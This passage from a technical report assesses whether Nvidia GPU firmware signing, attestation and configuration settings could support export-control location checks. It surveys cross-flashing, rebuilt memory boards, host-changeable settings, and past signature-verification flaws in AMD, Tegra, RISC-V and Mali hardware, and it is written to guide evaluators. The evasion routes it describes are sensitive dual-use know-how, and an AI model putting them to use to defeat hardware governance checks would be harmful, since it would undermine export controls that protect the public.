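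|---|---|---|---|---|
| gh100 | Hopper | 384 bytes | 384 bytes | RSA-3072 |
| gb10b | Blackwell | 384 bytes | 384 bytes | RSA-3072 |
| gb100, gb202 | Blackwell | 96 bytes | 97 bytes | 384-bit elliptic curve |
| gr100 | Rubin, judging by the name | 96 bytes | 97 bytes | 384-bit elliptic curve |

In RSA, the public key consists of a large number *n* and a small exponent *e*. To verify a signature *s*, the chip calculates

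*s*<sup>*e*</sup> mod *n*

and checks that the result encodes the hash of the file. In RSA-3072, *n* is 3,072 bits long, which is 384 bytes. The signature is a number smaller than *n*, so it fits in the same space. A public key of exactly 384 bytes suggests that the file contains only *n* and that the chip already knows *e*. Nvidia uses this arrangement in its DRIVE computers for cars, where the exponent is always 65,537.

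An elliptic-curve public key is a point with two coordinates, each of which takes 48 bytes on a 384-bit curve. The usual uncompressed format adds one byte at the front to identify the format, making 1 + 48 + 48 = 97 bytes. The signature is a pair of numbers of up to 48 bytes each, or 96 bytes in all. Tabi put five question marks after the figure of 97, but this format would produce that number.

The obvious candidate for the curve is P-384, a US government standard, but other 384-bit curves would give the same sizes. An evaluator who needs the algorithm for a formal assessment should get it from Nvidia rather than assume that the "RSA-3K" in the kernel documentation applies to every Blackwell product.

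By the usual estimates, forging an RSA-3072 signature would take about 2<sup>128</sup> operations, and forging one on a good 384-bit curve about 2<sup>192</sup>. No published attack comes close to breaking either, so the change of algorithm makes little difference to a holder who wants to remove a check today. A large quantum computer could break both. This could matter for chips that remain valuable for a long time, because Nvidia can't replace an algorithm built into a boot ROM.

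Older chips may have had a different weakness. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, traces data-centre firmware protection back to the 2017 V100, which used "AES Authentication". AES is a symmetric cipher, so the same secret key both creates and checks the authentication value. A chip that checks firmware this way has to contain a secret that could also approve altered firmware. If many chips shared the secret, extracting it from one could compromise all of them. RSA and elliptic-curve signatures avoid this problem because the chip needs only the public key.

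Nvidia also began encrypting firmware on the T4, a Turing accelerator, to make vulnerabilities harder for attackers to find. Encryption does not replace the signature, because a secure design should reject altered firmware even if an attacker has read the original code.

### The host supplies the public key

On Hopper and Blackwell, the host sends the boot message, which contains the key that the FSP uses to verify the FMC. The host therefore supplies the key for checking a signature that is meant to stop the host.

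In the Nova driver, code by NVIDIA (2026) copies the hash, public key and signature from the firmware file into the message. It checks that the hash is exactly 48 bytes and that the key and signature are each at most 384 bytes. If they are shorter, as on gb100, it fills the remaining space with zeros. It doesn't verify the signature, and a holder could delete any signature check added to the driver.

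Suppose the FSP only checked that the signature matched the supplied key. A holder could write an FMC that accepted any GSP-RM, create a new key pair, sign the FMC with the private key and send the public key to the GPU. The hash, key and signature would all match, and the FSP would start a program that Nvidia had never seen.

To prevent this, the chip has to compare the supplied public key with a value that the host can't change. That value can be the key itself or, to save space, its hash. The chip should verify the firmware only with a key that passes this comparison.

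NVIDIA's *Understanding Security* describes such a comparison for its DRIVE computers. The device maker permanently records a 256-bit hash of its public key in the chip's fuses. At start-up, the boot ROM reads the full key from ordinary storage, hashes it and compares the hash with the recorded one. It uses the key to check the boot software's signature only if the two hashes match. The hash takes a twelfth of the space of a 3,072-bit key, and an attacker who replaces the stored key can't make the replacement match.

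The public evidence for data-centre GPUs is less direct. The kernel documentation describes the FSP as checking the signature "against the provided public key and hash" and does not mention a comparison with a fixed value. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention a "key fused onto the GPU", but their sentence covers both the GPU's identity and its firmware, so they may mean the key the GPU uses to identify itself. They do state plainly that secure boot runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, which couldn't be true if the FSP accepted any key the host supplied.

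The FSP almost certainly makes the comparison. Nvidia has documented the technique for another product, and leaving it out would make the signature pointless. But an official should not have to infer this. Nvidia could state where each generation stores the fixed value, how many signing keys a chip accepts, and whether Nvidia can revoke a stolen one. An independent laboratory could also test whether an evaluation unit rejects a harmless image correctly signed with a key that isn't Nvidia's.

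### Nouveau and the locked clock speeds

For more than a decade, signed firmware has kept out the skilled programmers who developed Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia GPUs. Most of them were volunteers, and they built the driver largely by reverse engineering, studying how the hardware and Nvidia's own driver behave.

An Nvidia GPU starts at a low clock speed, and the driver has to raise it before the GPU can perform well. Nouveau's developers call this reclocking. They took years to work out how to do it on older cards, and Nvidia then began requiring signed firmware for it on newer ones.

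In *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, Ritger (2014), who worked at Nvidia, told the Nouveau developers on 26 September that Maxwell GPUs would restrict certain functions to Falcon firmware signed by Nvidia. Ritger wrote that the list of restricted functions was small but would probably grow, and suspected that the restriction would "not be the most popular decision". Nvidia also wanted to find a way to supply signed firmware that Nouveau could distribute.

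The Maxwell generation is a useful comparison because only some of its chips required signed firmware. The dates here come from *Status Report* (Herbst, Pitoiset and colleagues, 2016), a presentation by Nouveau's developers. The first Maxwell chips, the GM10x series, came out in February 2014, and Nouveau's developers had full manual reclocking for them ready for Linux 4.9, due at the end of 2016. The GM20x series came out in September 2014 and needed signed firmware for power management, including fan control, and for switching the GPU between programs, which Nouveau had to do to accelerate graphics.

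The developers looked for a way around the first restriction. Softpedia's *Nvidia in Hot Linux Water Again* quotes one who had spent "a lot of time trying to find a viable way" to switch programs without signed firmware and had found the restrictions excessive. Nvidia solved the problem by releasing the necessary signed files in February 2016, 17 months after the cards went on sale. Nouveau could then accelerate graphics on GM20x cards, but Nvidia did not release the power-management firmware.

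Without that firmware, Nouveau couldn't control the fans, and a card might overheat at a higher clock speed. Phoronix's *GeForce GTX 900 Series Re-Clocking Patches Updated By Karol Herbst* reported on code that could raise the clock speed on GM20x cards, but only for laptops, fanless cards or cards whose fans were controlled by something else. Signing therefore blocked the fan control that ordinary desktop cards needed to raise the clock speed safely, though it did not prevent every change to the clock speed.

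A signature requirement protects only the functions that the hardware reserves for signed code. If the host can reach the same function by another path, signing the firmware won't prevent that access. Anyone assessing a governance check therefore needs a list of what unsigned code on the host can still do, as well as evidence that the GPU rejects unsigned firmware.

Nouveau's problem continued with the next generations of GPU. In a presentation the following year, Nouveau (2017) reported that Nvidia had released graphics firmware for most Pascal cards about a year after launch, but still no power-management firmware, and that communication with Nvidia was "mostly down". When Nvidia later published technical documents on several GPU generations, TechRadar's *Nvidia gives a major boost to Nouveau open source driver for Linux* noted that they would not solve the clock-speed problem. The developers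 had more information about the hardware but still lacked Nvidia's signature.

Nouveau's status page still offers "little hope" of reclocking on GM20x, Pascal or Volta GPUs. The results by generation are:

| GPUs | First released | Nouveau's control of clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| First Maxwell chips (GM10x) | February 2014 | Manual |
| Later Maxwell chips (GM20x) | September 2014 | Generally none |
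| Pascal | 2016 | Generally none |
| Volta | 2017 | Generally none |
| Turing and later | 2018 | Automatic, using Nvidia's GSP firmware |

The loss of performance was severe, though the developers described it without benchmarks. Ekstrand (2022) wrote in *Introducing NVK* that most Nvidia cards ran at their minimum clock speeds under Nouveau and could be slower than some integrated graphics, the modest GPUs built into ordinary processors. In *NVK enabled for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs*, Ekstrand (2025) described most cards of those generations as "stuck forever at boot clocks". Such a GPU "barely runs fast enough to composite your desktop", meaning to combine the open windows into one screen image.

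Nouveau can run Turing and later GPUs at full speed, as Nvidia's own driver does, because Nvidia allowed it. These GPUs have a GSP, and *A Nouveau graphics driver update* (Corbet, 2023) reported that Nvidia let Linux use the GSP's firmware and let distributors ship it. The firmware handles power management, so Nouveau only has to load it and send it requests. The Nouveau project submitted the first support for this in November 2023, for inclusion in Linux 6.7 (Nouveau, 2023). It was on by default only for Ada Lovelace, and owners of Turing and Ampere cards had to turn it on.

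This didn't require anyone to break a signature, because Nouveau loaded the same kind of signed file that Nvidia's driver used and the GPU verified it in the normal way. The older cards confirm this, since developers with a general way past Nvidia's signatures could also have controlled the fans on GM20x and Pascal cards. Those cards have no GSP, Nvidia never released the firmware they needed, and most remain slow under Nouveau. Cooperation has since gone further. In April 2025 Ben Skeggs, a former Nouveau developer who had moved to Nvidia, contributed support for Hopper and Blackwell, which Airlie (2025) reviewed.

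Nouveau's experience is good evidence that capable programmers can't simply edit Nvidia's firmware and expect the GPU to run it. Nouveau's developers had physical possession of the cards, control of the host and a strong technical reason to try, much like the holder of an export-controlled accelerator. Their experience also suggests a way to discourage holders from removing a governance check, which is to put it in the signed firmware that manages clock speed on recent GPUs. A holder who removed that firmware to avoid the check might be left with a very slow accelerator.

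It is much weaker evidence about a government or a well-funded smuggling operation. Ekstrand described a project with a couple of part-time developers at Red Hat, a Linux company, and others working in their free time. They had no budget for laboratory attacks on silicon. Their users could also install Nvidia's own driver for free and get full speed immediately, so few people had much to gain from a break.

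The developers also needed a solution they could publish and Linux distributors could legally include. A stolen signing key or an attack that required opening each card would have been useless to them. A state could use either in secret on accelerators it already had. It could also pay specialists to spend years looking for bugs in the signature-checking code that might let altered firmware through without a forged signature.

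Nouveau's developers lacked a signed file that did what they wanted, but the holder of an AI accelerator may already have a signed GSP-RM release from before Nvidia added a location check. However, a verifier that finds old firmware on a GPU can't assume that the holder is trying to evade a check. Nouveau, for example, planned to stay on one release for as long as possible because Nvidia changes how drivers communicate with the firmware from version to version.

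## Inspect the firmware and settings stored on the board

The driver supplies GSP-RM, but the VBIOS is already on the GPU's board, as is the InfoROM, a small store that keeps settings between restarts. The chip's holder can try to change both. Signatures should prevent the GPU from running firmware that the holder wrote, but they may not stop the holder from installing an image that Nvidia signed for a different product or changing an official setting.

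### What the VBIOS contains

*VBIOS*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the VBIOS layout on the GA102, an Ampere chip for gaming and workstation cards. The VBIOS is a series of smaller images. The first is a standard BIOS image with tables that point to other data. The second contains a display driver, which lets the computer show a picture before the operating system loads. The last two contain secure firmware, including FWSEC and the start-up code that prepares the GPU after a reset. *VBIOS* lists Nvidia's reason for using two secure images as unknown.

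The VBIOS also sets limits for the board. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 4090 24 GB BIOS* (2023) lists the contents of a user-uploaded image. The image identifies the GPU model it is for and the type of memory it supports. It sets a power target of 450 watts, which the owner can raise to 600, and a maximum temperature of 88°C. Owners of gaming cards have long wanted to change these values, because a higher power limit lets the GPU stay at high clock speeds for longer.

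It is less clear which parts a signature covers. Linux kernel documentation shows FWSEC's signatures just before its code, but describes none for the tables or the display driver. Some check probably covers the tables too, since hobbyists say they cannot freely edit the images of recent cards. An evaluator should still ask Nvidia for a list of every region of the image and the signature, if any, that protects it. If a location check's code were signed but the value that enables it were in an unsigned table, a holder could turn off the check without changing the code.

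### Editing an image and cross-flashing

Writing a new image to the board's memory chip is called flashing. Editing the image first, perhaps to raise the power limit, invalidates Nvidia's signature. In cross-flashing, the holder installs an unmodified image that Nvidia signed for another board, so the signature is still valid. Blocking cross-flashing therefore also requires checking that the image belongs on this particular board.

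TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (2023) reports that some newer RTX 4090 cards ran at no more than 1.07 volts, while older ones could reach 1.1 volts. An owner could restore the higher voltage by installing a suitable firmware image from another RTX 4090. This changed the card's behavior even though all of its firmware came from Nvidia.

Until about 2013, owners could edit VBIOS images freely. TechPowerUp and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia vBIOS Modding Is Back After Signature Lock Broken* both date the signature checks to Maxwell, the generation that followed. Tom's Hardware adds that the checks hindered counterfeiters, who edit an old card's VBIOS so that it identifies itself as a newer model. However, a reader commenting on TechPowerUp's article wrote that Maxwell images were still freely editable and that Pascal was the first generation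 to block changes. Both accounts could be right if Maxwell checked only certain code and Pascal extended the check to the tables. That would also fit with Nouveau's developers having encountered signed firmware on the later Maxwell chips.

| GPUs | Can an owner edit the image? | Can an owner install another board's image? |
|---|---|---|
| Before Maxwell | Yes | Yes |
| Maxwell | Accounts disagree | Yes |
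| Pascal, Turing | TechPowerUp reported a way in 2023, but its readers disputed this | Yes, at least between similar cards |
| Ampere, Ada Lovelace gaming cards | Generally no, though repairers mention "custom" firmware | Yes, at least between similar cards |
| Hopper, Blackwell data-centre boards | Nvidia says no | No public account |

### What the 2023 flashing tools got past

In August 2023, TechPowerUp reported that two hobbyists had independently released tools for flashing almost any firmware image onto almost any Nvidia GeForce gaming GPU. According to the article, the tools allowed modified images on cards up to the Turing generation and cross-flashing, which installs firmware made for a different card, on cards up to the RTX 4090. The headline described the "signature lock" as broken.

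The article's description of how the tools worked suggests that they achieved less. Both were slightly modified copies of Nvidia's own flashing utility, which runs on the host and can refuse to write an image to the board. An altered copy can write the image anyway, but it can't change the GPU's boot ROM, which still checks signatures the next time the GPU starts.

Later comments support this reading. Readers of TechPowerUp's article wrote that the tools had not removed every restriction, and that nobody had made an image editor for Turing or newer cards. A commenter on OSnews argued that the tools had defeated only the utility's check that an image suited the card, and quoted one of the tools' developers, who did not believe the tool would allow "uncertified/modified BIOSes yet". The commenter added that a real break in Nvidia's signing would have let Nouveau's developers write their own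 firmware again. The comments are anonymous, but the last argument is easy to check. Nouveau still can't control the clock speed on most Pascal cards.

The tools probably got past the utility's compatibility check but not the GPU's signature check. This is reassuring about edited firmware but less so about cross-flashing, because the compatibility check ran on the host.

Sources disagree on whether the GPU itself checks compatibility. The OSnews commenter said that it checks only for a valid signature, and that all cards of one generation use the same signing key. But Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules* reported that the firmware compares its device ID, a number identifying the GPU model, with the one embedded in the chip. TechPowerUp's RTX 4090 examples use other RTX 4090 images, which would pass this comparison. They are good evidence that an owner can swap images between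 boards with the same GPU, but weak evidence about swaps between different models.

### Boards rebuilt with more memory

Workshops in China have gone much further than changing a power limit. They rebuild the RTX 4090, which Nvidia sells with 24 gigabytes of memory, as a 48-gigabyte card that can run larger AI models.

Tom's Hardware followed a Russian technician, VIK-on, through the process. The original board has twelve 2-gigabyte memory chips on one side. VIK-on soldered the GPU and these chips onto a custom board with room for chips on both sides, then added twelve more from broken cards. The board and cooler cost about $142 as a kit. Buying the twelve extra chips at $24 each would bring the total to about $430, on top of the original card.

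Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* described a finished card that ran games and language models with Nvidia's ordinary drivers. The trade has spread to other models, and TweakTown wrote that the 32-gigabyte RTX 4080 cards on China's second-hand market "look less like one-off repair shop projects". There are also reports of a Blackwell version, though Tom's Hardware's *Upgraded Nvidia RTX 5090 gets 128GB VRAM and $13,000 price tag* covered a single model that its seller called a prototype.

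A rebuilt card needs firmware that can use the added memory, and the reports differ on where it came from:

- Tom's Hardware wrote that VIK-on installed "leaked, modified firmware".
- PC Gamer's *Upgrading an RTX 4090 to 48 GB of VRAM is (slightly) easier* called it a leaked Nvidia BIOS.
- HotHardware's *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB* reported that the replacement board arrived with the firmware already on it.
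- The teardown article cited another YouTuber, who credited internal Nvidia tools that hackers had stolen. Modders could reportedly use them to change the memory configuration without invalidating any signature.

The technique appears to have started with repairs. According to Tom's Hardware, enthusiasts found in the Turing era that they could disable individual memory channels, the connections between the GPU and its memory chips. Repairers used this to save cards with a faulty channel, and some RTX 3090s reached the market with 20 gigabytes of memory instead of 24 as a result. Tom's Hardware's *Modders use jumper wires and a custom BIOS* describes the same kind of repair on a damaged RTX 4090. Modders then realised they could also configure a card for more memory.

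None of these accounts describes anyone forging Nvidia's signature or changing the boot ROM. Most likely, either the memory configuration can vary without breaking a signature, or somebody leaked a signed image for the larger configuration. But the reports rely on YouTubers and sellers, and none compares the firmware with Nvidia's original byte by byte. An independent laboratory could buy a rebuilt card and make that comparison, which would show whether the workshops can bypass the signature check or are only using a setting that Nvidia left open.

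Whatever the firmware turns out to be, a workshop that can solder a GPU with thousands of connections onto a new board can also replace the VBIOS memory chip or any other separate component. When the GPU moves, it keeps the identity information stored inside it, but anything on the old board stays behind. Designers should therefore keep the key for a location check inside the GPU's silicon.

The comparison with AI accelerators has limits. The H100's memory is inside the same package as the GPU, so a workshop couldn't enlarge it by soldering chips onto a new board. The H100 also has newer boot protections than the RTX 4090.

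### Settings that change behaviour without new firmware

On Hopper and Blackwell, a system called Product Reconfiguration Control lets software read and change the GPU's configuration through the FSP. Linux kernel documentation calls the individual settings "knobs". Each knob has an active value, which applies until the next start, and a persistent value in the InfoROM, which applies from the next start onwards. The knobs cover:

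- vGPU mode, which lets several virtual machines share a GPU;
- memory error correction (ECC), which detects and repairs corrupted data;
- confidential-computing mode;
- the configuration of NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs.

Nvidia has long sold boards with such settings. According to Nvidia's *gpumodeswitch User Guide*, the older Tesla M60 and M6 can switch between a compute mode and a graphics mode, and vGPU works only in graphics mode.

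Whoever administers the server can generally change these settings. According to Nvidia's manual for its standard management program, changing the ECC mode requires administrator rights on the host and takes effect after a reboot. Nvidia's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode* explains how an administrator can set that mode for a whole cluster or a single machine. According to Nvidia's *Releases* (2026), the May 2026 version of another Nvidia tool added the ability to write knobs directly. The release notes don't specify whether the FSP accepts every change or reserves some knobs for Nvidia.

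A customer renting a GPU may have less control. Moon (2025), in *How can I change the CC mode of H100 NVL*, described trying to turn off confidential computing from inside a rented Microsoft virtual machine and getting a message that the operation was not permitted. This restriction wouldn't apply to the holder of a smuggled H100, who has the whole server.

Confidential-computing mode matters most for governance because Hopper's signed attestations are documented as part of it. If an official relied on those attestations, a holder might stop them by turning the mode off. The holder could also have an honest reason to turn it off, since the mode has many limitations. For example, its standard form allows only one GPU per virtual machine, though a variant supports eight Hopper GPUs together (Nvidia, 2025). A governance check that depended on this mode would need a rule requiring the holder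 to leave it on.

### Whether attestation reports the settings

A changeable setting is less of a problem if a remote verifier can detect the change. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results that its attestation software returns, including the hardware model, the VBIOS and driver versions, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled. The list has no separate result for vGPU mode, ECC or NVLink configuration.

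The underlying evidence contains more than these labels. A GPU's attestation report has 64 measurement records, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* says cover firmware and configuration. According to an answer in the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the signed measurements include the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads. That firmware should include GSP-RM, but a verifier would have to compare its measurements as well as the VBIOS ones.

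Changes to the hardware can unintentionally affect the attestation result. On some Hopper GPUs, Nvidia's diagnostics permanently disable a faulty memory channel by programming fuses, much as repair shops disable channels on gaming cards. Nvidia warned that the repair changed the measurements, so genuine GPUs failed attestation until customers installed a newer driver. Nvidia also says that a GPU started in "devtools" mode, a developer version of confidential computing, will fail attestation.

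| Setting or change | Does public documentation show that attestation detects it? |
|---|---|
| Debugging enabled | Yes, as a named result |
| "Devtools" mode | Yes, attestation fails |
| Memory channel disabled with fuses | Yes, the measurements change |
| vGPU mode | No named result; the measurements might cover it |
| ECC | No named result; the measurements might cover it |
| NVLink configuration | No named result; the measurements might cover it |

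Nvidia could settle the uncertain rows by publishing what each of the 64 records measures. Its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* already lists each measurement for the ConnectX-8 network card, including a hash of the card's firmware configuration. Until Nvidia publishes an equivalent list for GPUs, an evaluator could change one official setting at a time on a test unit and see which records change.

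### Root-of-trust chips on DGX and HGX systems

DGX is Nvidia's range of complete AI servers, and HGX is the multi-GPU board that other manufacturers build into their own servers. These systems can include external root-of-trust chips, which check firmware on the board. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* identifies the H100's external root-of-trust chip as the CEC1736, a controller made by the US company Microchip.

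Nvidia documents how a verifier can also request these external chips' certificates and signed measurements through the baseboard management controller. The holder could block these replies, like the GPU's own, but shouldn't be able to forge them.

Nvidia's *Security* page for the DGX B200 says that a feature called Secure Flash prevents anyone from installing unsigned firmware. Nvidia encrypts firmware images with a different key for each "firmware class", and the component that decrypts an image must be at least as trusted as the one that checks its signature. Nvidia lists the same protections for the DGX H100 and H200.

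Separate encryption keys could stop a holder from loading one class of firmware in place of another. They might not prevent cross-flashing between products in the same class. Nvidia doesn't define the classes on these pages. Secure Flash has a similar limit, since an image for the wrong product is still signed.

The external chip is also a separate component, so a workshop might remove it or move the GPU to a board without one. Anyone relying on the chip should find out whether the GPU would still start without it. Removing the chip might not help a holder run altered code, since the FSP's boot ROM checks the same firmware, but it would disable any governance check that ran only on that chip.

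### Could a valid image for another product turn off the check?

Nvidia already makes different firmware for closely related accelerators. Its 2025 release notes list one VBIOS version for the H100 and H200 and separate ones for the H20 and H800, which Nvidia designed for China with reduced performance to meet export rules. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* also links each VBIOS to a product code.

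The Chip Security Act could add another reason for separate versions, because its rule would apply only abroad. Suppose Nvidia released two H100 images, an export image with a location check and a domestic image without one. A holder in Malaysia could try to install the domestic image. Its signature would be valid, and comparing device IDs wouldn't help because both images would be for the same GPU model.

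Attestation might not catch the swap either. The verifier normally uses the reference manifest for the VBIOS version the GPU reports, so a genuine domestic image would match its own manifest. The verifier would need a separate record showing that this GPU was sold for export and should run the export image to detect the swap.

Nvidia could avoid this by putting the check in every firmware image and using a fuse inside the GPU to turn it on for exported chips. Unlike a persistent value in the InfoROM, a fuse can't be rewritten to its earlier state. This would work only if every signed image the GPU accepts ran the check whenever the fuse was set, including images for repair, diagnostics and other products.

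An assessor should ask Nvidia for a list of every signed image that the GPU will start with and every setting that the host can change. The assessor should then examine whether any of them, including those meant for another product, could switch off the governance check.

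## Look for flaws in the signing itself

A GPU that accepts only signed firmware can still run altered code if the manufacturer made a mistake in how the chip checks signatures, or if someone else gets hold of the signing key. Both have happened on other products. The known cases fall into five classes, which differ in how many chips a single discovery exposes and whether the manufacturer can repair chips it has already sold.

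| Class of failure | Documented case | What it exposed | Repair after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or misused algorithm | AMD processors, disclosed in 2025 | Five generations of processor | Yes, if the owner installs a BIOS update |
| Boot ROM bug | Nvidia Tegra X1, 2018 | Every chip with the faulty ROM | No, though a product maker may be able to disable the faulty feature |
| Correct program, ambiguous specification | Nvidia firmware on RISC-V processors, 2021 | Possibly other chips built to the same specification | Depends on the chip |
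| No verification, or a gap between verification and use | Arm Mali GPUs, 2025 | GPUs that run whatever firmware the host loads | Proposed, but tested only in simulation |
| Stolen signing material | Nvidia driver certificates, 2022 | Windows computers | Yes, Microsoft can revoke a certificate |

None of these cases broke the root of trust in a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, but that is not evidence that the root of trust is sound. An evaluator should also read Nvidia's latest security bulletins on GSP and FSP firmware and the server maker's bulletins on the management controller.

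### AMD signed the wrong kind of hash

Microcode is low-level code inside a processor that carries out some of its instructions. AMD can correct it with signed patches, and the processor checks each patch's signature before loading it. In September 2024, researchers at Google told AMD that they could load patches AMD had never signed.

A signature covers only a file's hash, so it is also valid for any other file with the same hash. Instead of a hash function that prevents such matches, AMD had used CMAC, a message authentication code designed for people who share a secret key and want to detect changes to their messages. Apart from an adjustment to the last block, it processes a file in 16-byte blocks like this:

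*C*<sub>*i*</sub> = *E*<sub>*K*</sub>(*C*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ⊕ *M*<sub>*i*</sub>)

*M*<sub>*i*</sub> is the current block of the file, ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit, and *E*<sub>*K*</sub> is encryption with the secret key *K*. The last *C* is the result. Nobody can predict it without *K*, but anyone who has *K* can reverse the encryption, and so can alter a file and compensate for the change to keep the result the same. A proper hash function such as SHA-256 has no key, and nobody knows how to run it backwards.

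Every processor needed the key, *K*, to check a patch, so reading *K* out of one processor would have exposed all the others that shared it. The researchers found that an old Zen 1 processor used an example key printed in a US government standard. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's findings that AMD kept using this key until at least Zen 4.

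AMD used CMAC to hash both the patch and the public key that checks the patch's signature. Google's researchers made new public keys with the same CMAC result as AMD's real one, so the processor accepted them and the researchers didn't have to break RSA, the signature algorithm. This is relevant to Nvidia because Hopper and Blackwell GPUs also receive a public key from the host and need to compare it with a fixed value.

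Nvidia's boot message includes a 48-byte hash of the FMC, the first replaceable program on the GSP. SHA-384, a standard hash function, produces 48 bytes, while an AES-based CMAC produces 16. The size suggests that Nvidia didn't make AMD's mistake when hashing the firmware image. But Nvidia's public documentation doesn't explain how the FSP compares the key, so an evaluator should ask which hash function it uses there.

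AMD lists affected server processors from the EPYC 7001 series to the 9005 series, and added its Zen 5 generation in April 2025. An attacker needs administrator rights on the machine, which the holder of an export-controlled server already has. AMD had received no reports of anyone using the attack, according to MiTAC Computing's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025).

AMD repaired the flaw by replacing CMAC with a secure hash function. It gave the fix to computer makers on 17 December 2024, 83 days after Google's report. The plan was to keep the flaw secret until 3 February, but in January people noticed that ASUS had mentioned the fix on a public download page. Google published the full details and its tools in March.

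A fix also has to be installed on each machine. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), published 14 months after the disclosure, explains that a complete repair needs a new BIOS from the computer's maker and that an operating-system update is not enough. An owner who wants to load altered microcode can keep the old BIOS. However, AMD made the repair visible in its processors' attestation reports, so a remote customer can check for it before trusting a machine. A verifier for a governance check would need to be able to do the same, because it can't rely on the owner to install the update.

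### Tegra X1 and the boot ROM that nobody could update

In 2018 Katherine Temkin, of the hacking group ReSwitched, disclosed a bug in the boot ROM of the Tegra X1, a small Nvidia processor that Nintendo used in its Switch games console. The ROM has a recovery mode that accepts code over USB. In that mode, an attacker could control the length of a copy operation and make the chip write past the end of the memory set aside for the data. This buffer overflow let the attacker take control before secure boot had checked anything.

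NVD's *CVE-2018-6242*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists some Tegra processors released before 2016 as affected. According to Threatpost's *Exploit Targets Nvidia Tegra-Based Nintendo Systems*, Nvidia could make minor corrections to the ROM in the factory, but a fuse blocked further corrections once a device was finished. ReSwitched had no fix for devices that people had already bought.

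Some product makers could block access to the bug through recovery mode, although the bug itself remained in the ROM. Cisco (2018), which used the Tegra X1 in some of its equipment, released an update that permanently disabled that mode, even if the customer later returned to older software. Cisco's customers had a reason to install the update because they wanted this protection, but a Switch owner who wanted to run unapproved software had a reason to avoid it, as would the holder of a smuggled accelerator.

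Nvidia stressed in 2018 that an attacker needed physical access to the chip's USB connection. The head of a computer company told Threatpost that this limited the danger to a friend's prank or a theft. The access requirement doesn't help with export control, because the likely attacker has owned the hardware from the start.

Nvidia also said that the flaw did not affect its GPUs or the newer Tegra X2. But in December 2025 a speaker at a hacker conference in Germany presented a different flaw in the X2, also in the boot ROM's USB recovery mode. CCC's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* describes it as unpatchable and present in every X2.

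Recovery modes attract attackers because they have to accept code from outside when the normal software isn't working. Data-centre GPUs also need a way to recover from a failed firmware update. An evaluator should find out how much of that process runs from the boot ROM, what input it accepts before checking a signature, and whether Nvidia can permanently disable it with a fuse.

### Correct code on an ambiguous specification

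Programmers can rule out the kind of error that broke the Tegra X1. At the end of 2018 Nvidia began testing SPARK, a programming language with tools that can prove that a program has no buffer overflows or other run-time errors and that it does what its written specification requires. AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* reports that a small Nvidia team converted nearly all the code of two programs to SPARK in three months. One of the programs was a root of trust for several other security processors. Nvidia later used SPARK for boot ROM code and for the code that authenticates GPU firmware. One of its managers estimated that about 70% of common vulnerabilities "simply can't occur in SPARK". AdaCore sells the SPARK tools, so it has an interest in reporting success, but the type of guarantee is well established.

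Nvidia then had its own security researchers attack firmware written this way. *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (Moy, 2021) describes how they found a weakness in RISC-V, the instruction set of the processor that runs the firmware. An instruction set is the specification that both chip designers and programmers work from. RISC-V is an open one that Nvidia has planned to use in its GPUs' internal controllers since 2016.

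The weakness concerned the MTVEC register, which tells the processor where to continue when an error interrupts a program. The specification didn't define the register's initial value when the processor starts, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2021-1104* (2021). This ambiguity could allow fault injection, in which someone with physical access makes a chip malfunction by disturbing it, for example through its power supply, according to the summary of Zabrocki and Matrosov's talk *Glitching RISC-V chips* (2021). Matrosov explained how they had exploited the weakness on an Nvidia chip.

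The proof about the firmware was still correct, but it only showed what the program would do on a processor that worked as specified. The specification had a gap, and the attackers had made the processor malfunction. Moy lists other things that SPARK's prover does not check, including whether a program runs out of memory and whether it can withstand cosmic rays, which occasionally flip bits in a chip. Fault injection causes similar errors deliberately.

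Other RISC-V chips could have the same weakness if their designers also left the register's starting value undefined. Designers of new chips can make the hardware set the register to a safe value at startup. For chips already sold, the options depend on how early the replaceable firmware takes over, and OpenCVE lists no vendor fix. An attacker using fault injection has to open and disturb each machine separately, which is a lot of work for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs unless the first successful attack reveals a secret that all of them share.

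Formally proved software can also contain logical mistakes. *Exploitation in the era of formal verification*, a later talk by Zabrocki and Tereshkin of Nvidia's offensive security team, presented real vulnerabilities in such software and demonstrated an attack on one of them. When a manufacturer describes boot code as formally verified, an evaluator should therefore ask which properties the manufacturer proved and what it assumed about the hardware. Those assumptions matter a great deal to Nvidia. AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025) mentions another talk by Nvidia engineers, on how to secure an architecture with a billion cores.

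### Arm Mali GPUs and the FAARM proposal

*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports that Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones, load firmware without any signature check. The operating system's driver loads the firmware from an ordinary file onto a microcontroller that schedules the GPU's work and manages its memory. *FAARM* describes an attack by other researchers, MOLE, in which someone who controls the operating system replaces that file. The altered firmware can then copy protected data at more than 40 megabytes per second or change an AI model's results without any visible sign.

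A governance check in such firmware would be almost worthless, because the holder could delete it with a simple edit, without breaking any cryptography. Hasan's abstract extends the problem to "cloud accelerators", but the evidence concerns Mali GPUs. Nvidia's GPUs do verify their firmware. For another manufacturer's accelerator, the evaluator should first ask whether anything verifies the firmware.

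FAARM is Hasan's proposed repair. Arm processors separate software into privilege levels. Applications run at EL0, the operating system's kernel at EL1, and a small program called the secure monitor at EL3, where the kernel can't alter it. FAARM puts the secure monitor between the driver and the GPU:

1. The manufacturer signs each firmware image together with a manifest that states its version.
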